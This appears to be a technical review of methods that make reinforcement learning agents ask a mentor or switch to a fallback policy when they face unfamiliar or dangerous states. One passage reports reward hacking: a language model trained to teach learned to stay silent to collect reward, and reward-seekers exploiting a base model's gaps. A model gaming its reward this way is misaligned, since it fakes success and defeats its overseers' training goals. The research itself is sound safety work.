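The weight of the true world can fall through bad luck, but it rarely falls far. The expected value of 1 divided by that weight stays constant from step to step, which implies that the weight has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its initial value. If it stays high enough, the doomsday model stays in the agent's set. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a worst-case value of zero. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it, and if none does, the zero condition makes the agent ask. This gives the bound

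chance that the agent ever causes E without precedent ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E · w)

Suppose c_E = 0.001 and w = 0.01, and the designers accept a 5% chance of failure. Then 1 − β must be at most 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 5 in 10 million. The agent may ignore only theories whose combined weight is smaller than that. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor can loosen this limit by acting alone for a while at the start. If the weight of the true world rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in that time, 1 − β can be 50 times larger.

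The value of c_E may be the bigger problem. If every extra bit in a model's program halves the model's initial weight, then at c_E = 0.001 the program has only about ten bits to describe the event. An event that needs 100 bits would require 1 − β to be about 4 × 10^-34.

The same 5% covers all events with a c_E of at least 0.001 together, because the proof fails only if the weight of the true world falls too far. This helps safety, but most of these events are harmless. If switching on a new lamp and starting a fire are equally simple to describe, the agent is equally reluctant to do either.

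Simple new events also keep turning up. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous data sets. A very pessimistic agent could therefore go on avoiding harmless new events, or asking about them, for an extremely long time.

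### How early the agent asks

Cohen and Hutter don't analyse how early their agent asks for help. The rest of this discussion of their agent, including the figures, is an inference from their definitions.

Suppose the theories in the agent's set disagree only about what follows a single feared event E. If a plan leads to E after three more rewards of 0.4, its worst-case value is 0.4 × (1 − 0.99³), or about 0.012, which is tiny but not zero. The zero condition therefore holds only when every action the agent could take right now would cause E.

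If E is entering D, that moment comes in C, where it is too late for advice. The same happens with best-plan lookahead that checks only the current state. The theorem still holds if the mentor then moves the agent into D, because it excludes events that the mentor causes.

In the example, the agent avoids D because it plans ahead, and with β = 0.99 it stays in B without asking anyone. But planning ahead protects the agent only if the disaster would come soon enough. Suppose one plan is safe and earns 0.9 per step forever, while another earns 1 per step until a disaster that nobody can prevent once the plan has begun. If the disaster is at least 230 steps away, the agent prefers the second plan, because discounting gives the distant loss little weight. It then asks for help one step before the disaster.

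The comparison with the mentor can prompt a question earlier. If the agent in B is sure that the mentor would take the chute, it asks with a probability of about 23% per step: 0.90 × 25% for the worlds where D is very rewarding, plus 0.08 × 5% for those where it is moderately rewarding. The question comes in time, but the agent asks because of the prospect of a higher reward, not because of the danger. If the agent is sure that the mentor would stay in B, the comparison never prompts a question.

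The agent is better protected if it also fears the event "E has just become unavoidable". Taking the chute triggers this event immediately, so the chute's worst-case value in B is exactly zero, however far away the disaster is. The new event takes few extra words to describe, but checking for it can take a lot of computation. With four actions and 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences to search for an escape. A program may be able to recognize a disaster within the theorem's time limit but need longer to recognize that one has become unavoidable.

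Even then, the agent would usually avoid the chute without asking. In a world without chance, the zero condition can't warn the agent of E in time, because if every available action makes E unavoidable, E was already unavoidable.

The zero condition can apply much earlier if the agent's models include doomsday predictions for many different events. When every available action is new in some simple way, a different doomsday model can reduce each plan's worst-case value to zero. The condition then works much like a trigger based on the novelty of the proposed action, except that every available action must be new.

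Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating the agent may also ask for help more often than their definition requires. The definition finds a single worst world for each plan, while the algorithm finds the worst world again at every step. Suppose a plan earns rewards of 0 and then 1 in one world, and 1 and then 0 in another. The plan has a positive value in both worlds, but the algorithm takes the 0 from each and values the plan at 0.

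Cohen and Hutter do prove that a cautious mentor provides another form of early protection. They apply their theorem to the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take. If a program can check for this event within the limits, the chance that it ever happens approaches zero as β approaches 1. A mentor who would never take the chute in B thus keeps the agent out of D, even if the agent knows nothing about D.

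### Delegating to avoid traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) bases its trigger for asking entirely on the actions that the mentor would never take. The paper is about traps, which are states that permanently lower the reward an agent can earn, and its opening example has the same structure as the Heaven or Hell problem. Most theory assumes that there are no traps or that the world resets after each episode. Kosoy notes that algorithms built on these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is unacceptable for a spaceship or a surgical robot.

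Her agent has a finite number N of hypotheses, each about both the world and the mentor, whom she calls the advisor. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and tries to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any other hypothesis it still considers possible implies that the mentor would never take that action in that state. If one does, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It then updates its beliefs based on the mentor's action and what follows. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

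In the Heaven or Hell problem, there are two hypotheses, one for each action that might lead to Heaven. The agent draws one and considers the action that would lead to Heaven if that hypothesis were true. Whichever it draws, the mentor would never take that action if the other hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates. The mentor goes to Heaven, which rules out the wrong hypothesis.

Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that lowers the reward the agent can get in the long run, and that in every state the mentor takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some small ε. The first assumption makes the trigger safe. As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, any action it takes without asking is one the mentor might have taken, so it can't lead into a trap. The second lets the agent learn good behaviour from a mediocre mentor and, if there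 are no traps, even from one who acts at random.

Like the distance rule, this trigger checks only the action the agent is about to take, but it still makes the agent ask for help in time. If a hypothesis the agent still considers possible implies that the mentor never takes the chute, the agent delegates to the mentor in B, before the point of no return. The agent looks ahead to work out which policy earns the most, but it can rely on the mentor, who is always available, to avoid danger.

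The agent also learns from each delegation. Some hypotheses give the proposed action a probability above ε and at least one gives it zero, so seeing what the mentor does helps to tell them apart. The agent starts with only ln N units of uncertainty, which limits the expected number of delegations to about a constant times ln N / (ηε).

A lower η means more delegations, but a higher one makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis, after which it may enter a trap. The chance of discarding it is at most η(N − 1), or about 1% with 100 hypotheses and η = 0.0001.

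Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy from the starting state, on a scale from 0 to 1. With suitable settings and a discount factor γ close enough to 1,

regret < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions, t measures how costly a mistake can be if it doesn't lead into a trap, and C is a constant. Cohen and Hutter say that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps. Kosoy obtains one by limiting the agent to a finite list of hypotheses and the mentor to actions that avoid traps.

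The bound is useful only over very long horizons. With 100 hypotheses, the factor N^(6/4) is 1,000. If we ignore the constant and everything else in the square brackets, 1 − γ must be 10^-20 to bring the regret bound down to 0.01, which means a horizon of about 10^20 steps. However, a horizon 10,000 times longer requires only about ten times as many delegations.

Kosoy's analysis covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. The algorithm's settings also depend on the discount factor, so an agent meant to plan further ahead needs different settings from the start.

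### Pessimism about the mentor

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) apply pessimism to theories about the mentor instead of theories about the world. Their agent has no reward to maximize and only tries to act as the mentor would. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading theories assigns to the mentor taking that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the mentor.

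If one theory gives the mentor a 90% chance of braking and a 10% chance of accelerating, and another gives 60% and 40%, the agent brakes 60% of the time, accelerates 10% of the time and asks 30% of the time. It asks more often when its theories disagree more. If they all give the mentor an equal chance of braking or accelerating, it doesn't ask, because its uncertainty comes from chance in the mentor's choice rather than from its own ignorance.

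The paper proves that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so questions become rare. It also proves that an event very unlikely under the mentor remains unlikely under the agent. This holds for events that unfold over a whole run as well as those caused by a single action, so it covers disasters that happen long after the agent's decisive mistake.

The constants are enormous, though. With two actions, an initial weight of 0.01 on the true theory and a 5% chance of ever dropping that theory, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 4 × 10^13, which restricts nothing until the run is longer than 40 trillion steps. For a run of 1,000 steps, the limit on an event's probability falls below 100% only if the mentor's chance of causing it is less than roughly 1 in 10^1,500,000.

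The agent did much better than this in a toy experiment. It chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The agent started with about half a million theories of how a human employee chose. No client left in 20 runs of 32,768 steps. The agent asked for help about 487 times per run, which is 1.5% of all steps, or about 4% of those on which a client wanted a recommendation.

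In 2024 Cohen and colleagues showed why it matters that such an agent underestimates the mentor's probabilities. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalizing it for departing too far from a base model that predicts human text. In a new situation, a careful predictor gives some probability to simple behaviour that no human would show, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit this. They prove that after any simple unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while departing only slightly from the predictor.

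The researchers also trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive a simulated student's replies were. It learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and reliably gave it a reward of 0.5. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the original model's teaching to that of the most heavily trained version in 89% of pairs.

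The proposed remedy uses the pessimistic imitator as the base model. As long as the true theory of the mentor remains among the leading ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor would. An agent that stays close to the imitator is then guaranteed to stay at least as close to the mentor. Sometimes no action is acceptable, and the agent should ask for help.

### What an agent would have to compute

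None of these idealized agents can run at a realistic scale. Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm examines every possible history up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about 10^414 histories of that length. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only when its class of world models is very simple.

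The 2024 paper on language models doesn't test the pessimistic imitator, because no one yet knows how to approximate it tractably. An ensemble of models might stand in for the set of leading theories, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities. Young's eight networks are a good reason for that reluctance, because their disagreement almost disappeared even though there were still gaps in what they had learned.

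*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check on single actions that doesn't require searching through all plans. The check multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm that theory predicts. It rejects the action if the theory with the largest product predicts too high a probability of harm.

Suppose that three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 90%. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.009, 0.024 and 0.018. The second product is the largest, so the check uses the second theory's probability, 30%. The weighted average would be only 5%. But if the third theory is true, 30% is still far too low. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations from a fixed source, the estimate eventually stops being too low, as long as the true theory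 had some weight at the start. They don't say how much data this takes, and they leave open how to estimate the weights in practice.

The harm in this check can be any event to which each theory assigns a probability, including reaching a harmful state at some later step, so the check could reject the chute while the agent is still in B. But the probability of reaching such a state depends on what the agent does afterwards. To avoid searching through every plan again, the check has to assume a policy for the later steps, and the simplest choice is the one the agent is already following.

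## Adding up uncertainty along the current plan

An agent can judge its current policy without searching through plans, because a total over the future splits into the present step and the rest. Future novelty under the current policy, F(s), satisfies

F(s) = n₀ + γ × (the average of F over the possible next states)

This is a Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) uses to estimate future reward. The agent keeps an estimate of F for every state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state it left towards the sum of the novelty it measured there and γ times the estimate for the state it reached. Over many runs, novelty at the end of a route affects the estimates for earlier and earlier states, back to the start.

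### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, applied the same idea to uncertainty about reward. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. With limited data, many Q-values are plausible, and their variance measures the agent's epistemic uncertainty. The equation is

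u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² × (the average of u over the next state and action)

Here ν is the local uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the reward and outcome of this one step. If the agent counts its visits, ν is at most a constant divided by the number of times it has tried the action in that state, so ν measures novelty.

The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². With γ = 0.99, an event 100 steps ahead keeps 13% of its weight under γ², compared with 37% under γ. A trigger based on variance therefore has about half the horizon of one based on F.

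O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is never smaller than the true variance if the policy is fixed, average rewards are bounded and the agent can't return to a state within a run. The theorem covers runs of fixed length without a discount. They add γ² in the version for neural networks, which they call a heuristic.

The equation adds variances, not standard deviations, and this matters on long routes. Suppose ten steps have independent uncertain rewards, each with variance 0.1. The total has variance 1, so its standard deviation is also 1. Adding the ten standard deviations would give 3.2, overstating the route's uncertainty by a factor of about three.

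But errors are often not independent. A robot that has misjudged the friction of the floor is wrong in the same direction at every step. If the ten errors are identical, the true variance is 10, and the equation's answer of 1 is much too low. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, state that the agent's uncertainty about transitions from one state must be independent of its uncertainty about transitions from another. This assumption is natural for a table with a separate entry for each state, but not for a neural network that generalizes across states.

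### When a high value means "ask"

O'Donoghue and colleagues designed the equation for exploration. Their agent adds random noise to each Q-value in proportion to the square root of u, so it more often tries actions whose consequences it knows little about. This improved a standard algorithm's performance on 51 of 57 Atari games. Recent work still uses the equation mostly for exploration. *Count Counts* (2025) derives an exploration bonus from it for language models learning to reason, and *Mind Dreamer* (2026) uses a variant to value states for the information they lead to.

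An exploring agent goes where u is high, and the data it collects there lowers u. An agent that stops when u is high collects no data there, so u stays high. It has to ask the mentor for help instead and learn from what the mentor does, or high u will stop it again on every run.

The two uses also tolerate different errors. Luis and colleagues derive an equation that gives the exact variance under the same assumptions as earlier work. In a small example, the true variance is 15.7, while the tightest earlier version of the equation gives 21.3. The earlier equations overestimate the variance when the next state depends on chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of entering a state whose value has a variance of 25, and otherwise enters a state whose value it knows. Without discounting, the earlier equations give half of 25, or 12.5. The true figure is 6.25, because only half of the uncertain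 value enters the average, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four.

The excess wastes an explorer's trials, but 12.5 may well be the better number for a trigger, because the agent has a 50% chance of ending up somewhere it doesn't understand. The exact variance measures how uncertain the agent is about its average reward, which isn't quite what a mentor needs to know.

### Sums against single peaks

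A sum can rank two routes in the wrong order. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the threshold on u is 0.4. One route has 100 steps, each with a local uncertainty of 0.01. The other is completely familiar except for one step, ten steps ahead, with a local uncertainty of 0.4.

| Route | Discounted sum | Largest discounted step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mild steps | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| One sharp step, ten steps ahead | 0.33 | 0.33 |

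The trigger keeps firing for the first 21 steps of the mild route, but on the sharp route it fires only when the agent reaches the unfamiliar step. It was meant to fire before then.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the small numbers mean. If 0.01 were the chance of an irreversible error at each step, the mild route would end in one 63% of the time and the sharp route 40%, so the sum would rank them correctly. But an ensemble's disagreement rarely falls to zero, even in familiar states. If 0.01 is this background level, the sum mostly measures the length of the route. One remedy is to subtract the background from each step before adding. The mild route then scores 0 and the sharp one about 0.32, and a threshold of 0.3 separates them.

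Another remedy is to pass the highest uncertainty back along the plan instead of the sum. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) does something close to this with a learned score for how likely a human is to intervene. Training pushes the score towards +1 for actions that differ clearly from the human's and towards −1 for the human's own. It also pulls each score towards γ times the highest score in the next state. Because scores aren't summed, a series of mild ones doesn't add up to a high one. In simulated driving and grid tasks, the method improved on an earlier uncertainty-based method by 40% in both human workload and learning efficiency. The score is also trained directly on the human's corrections, so this result doesn't show how much looking ahead helped.

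Averaging over possible outcomes can also hide a peak in uncertainty. A 5% chance of entering a region with a total uncertainty of 4 adds only 0.2 to the sum, before any discount.

A learned sum also can't count the uncertain steps that lie beyond the data. In the four-room building, no run has gone beyond C. The untried exit from C can still raise the estimate in C, and from there in B and A, provided the engineer hasn't marked arrival in C as the end of a run. But the exit counts as one uncertain step, whether D is a dead end or leads to many more unfamiliar places.

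### Handing over while the fallback still works

The clearest recent use of summed uncertainty as a trigger is SOOPER, an algorithm that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, designed for agents that learn while operating. The agent has a cautious fallback policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and a limit d on the discounted cost of a run. Before each action, it calculates

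cost so far + γ^t × (future cost + λ × future model uncertainty)

where t is the current step and both future terms are expected discounted sums. If the total reaches d, the fallback policy chooses the action instead. The uncertainty comes from disagreement in an ensemble of world models, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

The future terms assume that the agent takes the proposed action once and then hands over to the fallback policy, rather than continuing with its current policy. This changes where the alarm comes. Suppose the fallback policy in the four-room building would always return to A if it could. In A, the agent proposes walking to B, where the fallback could turn round, so there is no alarm. In B, the agent proposes the chute, after which the fallback could only go on into D, so the alarm comes in B. Best-plan lookahead applied to the proposed action also raises the alarm there,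 but it has to find the best plan, while SOOPER only has to evaluate one fallback.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. The proof requires a fallback policy that is safe by itself, a model whose error bars contain the truth, and a large λ, with a factor γ/(1 − γ) that equals 99 when γ = 0.99. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks in their main comparison. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car earned about twice the reward of its fallback policy and kept to the limit throughout.

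The limit applies to cost discounted from the start of the run, so the same predicted costs are less likely to trigger a handover later in the run. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step after step 500 adds about 0.66 to the discounted total. If the limit is 1 and the agent has had no costs so far, these predicted costs alone wouldn't trigger a handover.

Many recent methods don't add up uncertainty along the plan. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) use a risk critic to predict future failures, but their separate uncertainty test covers only the critic's estimate for the current state and action. Similarly, the power-grid controller in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) switches to a conventional optimizer when an epistemic uncertainty score for the current state and action reaches a threshold.

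### HULA and the spread of outcomes

An early trigger based on policy lookahead used a different kind of uncertainty, the variance of the agent's return. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, proposed HULA, an agent that asks an expert when this variance is high. The return is the total discounted reward that a run produces, so its variance measures how much that total differs from run to run.

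The return R equals the present reward r plus γ times the later return R′. Squaring this and taking averages gives a recursion for M, the average squared return:

M(s, a) = r² + 2γr × Q(s′, a′) + γ² × M(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the agent averages over them by learning from samples. (The paper's printed formula omits the r in the middle term.) The variance is then M − Q². At deployment, the agent takes the expert's action if the variance is at least ε, and its own action otherwise.

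Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1, falling into a trap earns −1 and nothing else matters. If the agent reaches the goal 90% of the time, Q is 0.8, M is 1 and the variance is 0.36. If it reaches the goal half the time, the variance is 1.

Singi and colleagues tested HULA in slippery grid worlds, where the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise, and traps ended the run. In a third grid world, the agent saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it and couldn't always tell where it was. The researchers checked the learned variances by running the same policy many times without the expert and comparing which states had the highest variance.

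| World | Overlap in the top five states | Overlap in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Traps | 80% | 80% |
| Shortcut between traps | 20% | 60% |
| Limited view | 80% | 70% |

So with a budget for only five states in the shortcut world, HULA would have picked one of the right ones.

HULA never calls the expert during training. The rival method, which treated a call as another action and penalized it to discourage overuse, needed about 70,000 expert calls to train each agent in the fully visible worlds, more than any human could supply. With the same number of calls at deployment, HULA still did about as well in the trap world, and it did better in the limited-view world when the budget was more than two and at most eight calls.

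The rival agent earned more in the shortcut world. It had learned that the expert would be available in the narrow alley between the traps, so it took the alley and asked for help. HULA had learned its route without an expert, and the alley is a bad choice for an agent that slips more often than not, so HULA went around it. Adding an expert at deployment changes who acts in uncertain states, but not the Q-values that determine where the agent goes.

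Any forecast that leaves out future help has this gap. But an agent that goes around the alley doesn't need anyone to be available to help it there.

### Chance, confident mistakes and the value of advice

HULA's signal doesn't distinguish randomness in the environment from the agent's inexperience, though the two call for different responses. Randomness alone can trigger a call for help, however much experience the agent has. This worked in the slippery worlds because the expert's actions never slipped, so a call removed the randomness as well as supplying advice. If a mentor can only name an action, the agent can still slip when it carries out that action.

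The signal is also absent when the agent is sure to fail. In the example with rewards of 1 and −1, a 10% chance of success gives the same variance as a 90% chance, and certain failure gives zero. If the agent always takes a wrong turn that a mentor could correct, that mistake won't prompt HULA to ask for help. HULA also won't detect that a bridge has disappeared since training if every earlier crossing went well.

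Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already used a signal meant to measure what the agent doesn't know. Their network makes five separate estimates of the Q-values, and the agent asks for help when the variance among them exceeds a fixed threshold. The paper presents this variance as uncertainty about the current state, but it also partly reflects uncertainty about later states. Each estimate learns from its own prediction for the next state, so disagreement about a later state passes back to earlier ones.

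In the grid world used by Da Silva and colleagues, any move next to a hole carried a 25% risk of falling in. An agent with a trigger like HULA's could keep asking for help there forever. Their agent stopped asking once its estimates agreed, with advice left in its budget. It tied for the best result in that world and did best in the video game Pong, using less advice than the other advised agents in both. But the method was meant to speed up learning, and the agent asked only during training. Its thresholds of 0.11 and 0.1 also depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward quadruples the variance.

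Researchers working on autonomous driving have used both signals. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, estimate the spread of returns and the disagreement between estimates separately. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, train a simulated car that asks an expert for help when either signal is high compared with its recent values. At junctions with fairly dense traffic, advice for one step at a time barely helped. When the expert drove for five steps at a time, with a five-step pause before the next request, the success rate after training rose from 67% to 74%.

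After training, with no expert available, Abouelazm and colleagues made the car brake to a stop whenever the spread of returns was unusually high. Success rose to 76%, a small gain given the variation between runs. Still, chance is a better reason to brake than to ask for advice. A driver can't know whether a car will come out from behind a parked lorry, but stopping reduces the danger if one does.

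Even a perfect measure of an agent's ignorance wouldn't measure the value of advice. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) point out in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in a novel state needs no advice if the same action is best under every plausible theory. Asking may still be worthwhile in a familiar state if a small change in the agent's estimates would change its choice.

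They tested this on simple navigation tasks with small language models as advisors. A trigger based only on epistemic uncertainty fired in nearly every state, and the agent did worse than one that never asked, partly because the advice was often bad. Shihab and colleagues instead had the agent predict the possible answers and ask only if they were likely to improve its decision enough to justify a call. On one of two tasks, this beat never asking and used about 80 calls, compared with 3,400 for an agent that always asked. But spending the same number of calls early in each episode worked about as well, so the gain came from asking rarely, not from choosing the right moments.

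## Detecting when unfamiliar states can no longer be avoided

Summing uncertainty along the current plan shows whether the agent is heading toward unfamiliar states, but not whether it could still avoid them. Best-plan lookahead checks whether any plan would still keep the agent in familiar states.

### Keeping the worst moment

Methods of this kind usually score a plan by its worst moment instead of a sum. If n(s) is the novelty of state s, its score is

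M(s) = the larger of n(s) and γ × (the lowest M among the states the agent could go to next)

For policy lookahead, the score of the state that the current policy leads to replaces the lowest one.

Suppose that in the building with four rooms, A and B have a novelty of 0, C has 0.1 and D has 0.9. The alarm threshold is 0.5 and γ is 0.95. The recursion is easiest to solve from the end. D scores 0.9, as long as nothing beyond it is more novel. The only exit from C leads to D, so C scores 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, even though C looks familiar. The agent can walk back and forth between A and B forever, so both score 0. The agent scores a proposed action in the same way, using only the state the action leads to. In B, going back to A scores 0 and taking the chute scores 0.81.

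| State or action | Novelty | Best-plan lookahead | Policy lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Taking the chute in B | – | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Best-plan lookahead raises the alarm exactly when the agent proposes the chute, while policy lookahead has already raised it in A.

Both kinds of lookahead depend heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, C scores only 0.45 and the chute 0.23, so neither raises an alarm before D. A state with a novelty of 0.9 can raise an alarm at most 11 steps ahead with γ = 0.95, and at most 58 with γ = 0.99. If the point of no return is more steps before that state, the agent passes it without an alarm.

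Setting γ to 1 removes this limit, but the recursion then has more than one solution. A and B could both score 0.3, for example, because each room's score would follow from the other's. Starting with every state's own novelty as its score and applying the recursion repeatedly solves this problem and gives A and B the correct score of 0.

### Lyapunov density models

In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) learn such a score from recorded runs. They first fit a density model, which estimates how common each combination of state and action is in the data. Novelty is the negative natural logarithm of this density, so a combination that makes up 1% of the data has a novelty of 4.6, and one that makes up 0.01% has 9.2. They then train a neural network to estimate the worst-moment score of each combination, and learn a policy that keeps this score as low as possible.

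The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove that a system is stable. A Lyapunov function is like a measure of energy that a controller can always keep from rising. Similarly, the agent can always follow an action with another whose score is no higher.

This property guarantees that if the agent takes an action with a score of at most −log c, it can continue forever without using any combination whose density is below c. The guarantee requires an exact score, no discounting and a deterministic environment. Discounting weakens the guarantee over time, even if the network has learned the discounted score perfectly. If c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed density falls to 0.022 after 50 steps and 0.002 after 100.

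Planning a fixed number of steps ahead with the density model alone doesn't give the same protection. Kang and colleagues construct a world in which the agent moves along a line and earns reward for moving right. In the data, a player starts in the middle and walks H steps either left or right. At the left end the player always stands still, but at the right end they do something different each time, so every action there is rare. A planner that looks H steps ahead finds H familiar steps to the right and takes the first one. After that step, the data contain only moves to the right, so the agent has to continue to the end, where every action is unfamiliar. Such a world exists for any H, with the unfamiliar actions starting one step beyond the planner's horizon. The worst-moment score rules out the first step to the right because the recursion carries the novelty at the end back to that step.

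Starting in a familiar state doesn't guarantee that the agent can stay in familiar states either. The paper also studies a system that spirals outwards unless a controller pushes it back, and shows a familiar state from which the system is bound to leave the familiar region. How much of that region the agent can stay in depends on how the data were collected. With data from random pushes, it could stay only in a very small area near the centre at a high density, but with data from a controller that pulled the system inwards, it could stay in most of the region.

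In the four rooms, the data contain no action in C, so the score there depends on how the network extrapolates. Kang and colleagues therefore add a training term that counteracts overly low scores for actions outside the data.

They tested the method on a simulated one-legged robot, a lunar lander and a simulated diabetes patient whose blood glucose the agent had to control. In each task, the agent planned with a learned model and could only use actions that scored below a threshold. With the best threshold for each method, this agent earned a higher median reward than agents limited by a density model or by ensemble disagreement, and a higher one than an agent with no limit. When the threshold was too lax, the one-legged robot fell over. When it was too strict, the robot stood still, which kept it in familiar states.

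### In-distribution barrier functions

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) pursues the same aim without the recursion. A barrier function is positive inside a safe region and negative outside it. A filter limits how fast the function's value may fall, and the limit tightens as the value nears zero, so the system can approach the boundary but not cross it. The filter replaces each proposed action with the most similar one that respects this limit.

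The method needs only recordings of safe behaviour. A network learns to give positive values to the states in the recordings. To obtain negative examples, the researchers select actions that the demonstrator would be unlikely to take and use a learned model to predict the state that each one leads to in one step. The recordings must not include states from which a crash is already unavoidable. If a recording stopped just before a crash, the network would learn to treat the states leading up to it as safe.

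The training enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled points, so Castañeda and colleagues don't guarantee that the system stays in familiar states. In simulation without the filter, a robot in a room with an obstacle spent 47% of its time in collision or outside the room. The filter reduced this to 0.3%. For a car in a corridor, it reduced the time in collision from 81% to 1.6%.

A simpler filter that rejected actions with a low density in the data reached 2.5% and 8.8% at its strictest setting. It also changed the original commands 1.7 times as much in the room and 2.7 times as much in the corridor. A filter based on ensemble disagreement hardly helped. Part of the difference may be due to how the researchers built these two filters. Both let the original command through whenever none of 200 sampled actions passed the check, and a filter that doesn't look ahead is most likely to run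 out of acceptable actions just when one is needed.

### UNISafe

UNISafe, Seo and colleagues' filter, combines best-plan lookahead with information about past failures. Its world model compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarizes the scene, and predicts the next latent state for any action.

The filter uses two safety margins. The first comes from a classifier trained on images labelled as safe or failed. It is positive if nothing has gone wrong and negative if, for example, a block has fallen. The second is κ(ε − u), where u is the ensemble's disagreement about the latest transition, ε is a threshold from conformal calibration and κ is a scaling constant. This margin is negative whenever the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The overall margin ℓ is the smaller of the two, so the filter treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure.

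The next step is reachability analysis, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. For each latent state z, it calculates a safety value:

V(z) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(z) + γ × (the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest V the agent can reach next)

This is the earlier recursion with its sign reversed, so high values are safe, and the discount is slightly different. A negative V means the agent will fail whatever it does. In the four rooms, with ε = 0.5, κ = 1 and γ = 0.95, A and B have a value of 0.5 and C has a value of −0.36, so the filter rejects the chute.

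A computer can solve this equation on a grid for a simulated car whose state is three numbers, but not for camera images, so Seo and colleagues use reinforcement learning. One network learns V, and another learns a policy that keeps V as high as possible. Both learn from the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to cause accidents during this stage. The second network is the fallback policy. It chooses the action whenever the value of the predicted next state is too low.

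The known failures are normally chosen before training. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a related filter that lets a user specify, while the robot is operating, what it should avoid by providing an image.

### Predictions that look too familiar

Reachability analysis is only as reliable as the predictions it uses. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) defines a hallucination as a world model output that looks plausible but doesn't match reality. Hallucinations can arise when the model encodes an image, predicts the next latent state or turns that state back into an image. An error in an early stage carries over into the later ones.

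Suppose a world model has no data on D and wrongly predicts that the exit from C leads back to A. A check on the predicted state alone finds nothing unusual, so C scores 0.1 and the chute passes the check. A check that measures the novelty of the state and action together would still raise the alarm, because leaving C is itself unfamiliar.

In the car experiment described earlier, Seo and colleagues got their best results by measuring ensemble disagreement about the state and action together. The filter then recognized 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. But these results depended on the choice of threshold. When the researchers raised it by 0.3, the filter recognized only 43% of the unsafe states.

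Including the action doesn't solve the problem for long predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of world model on four simulated movement tasks. They had the models predict 50 steps without new observations, then compared the predictions with what happened when the simulator ran the same actions. After an unfamiliar start, the ensemble's disagreement started high but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted towards parts of the latent space with plenty of training data. They also overestimated the reward.

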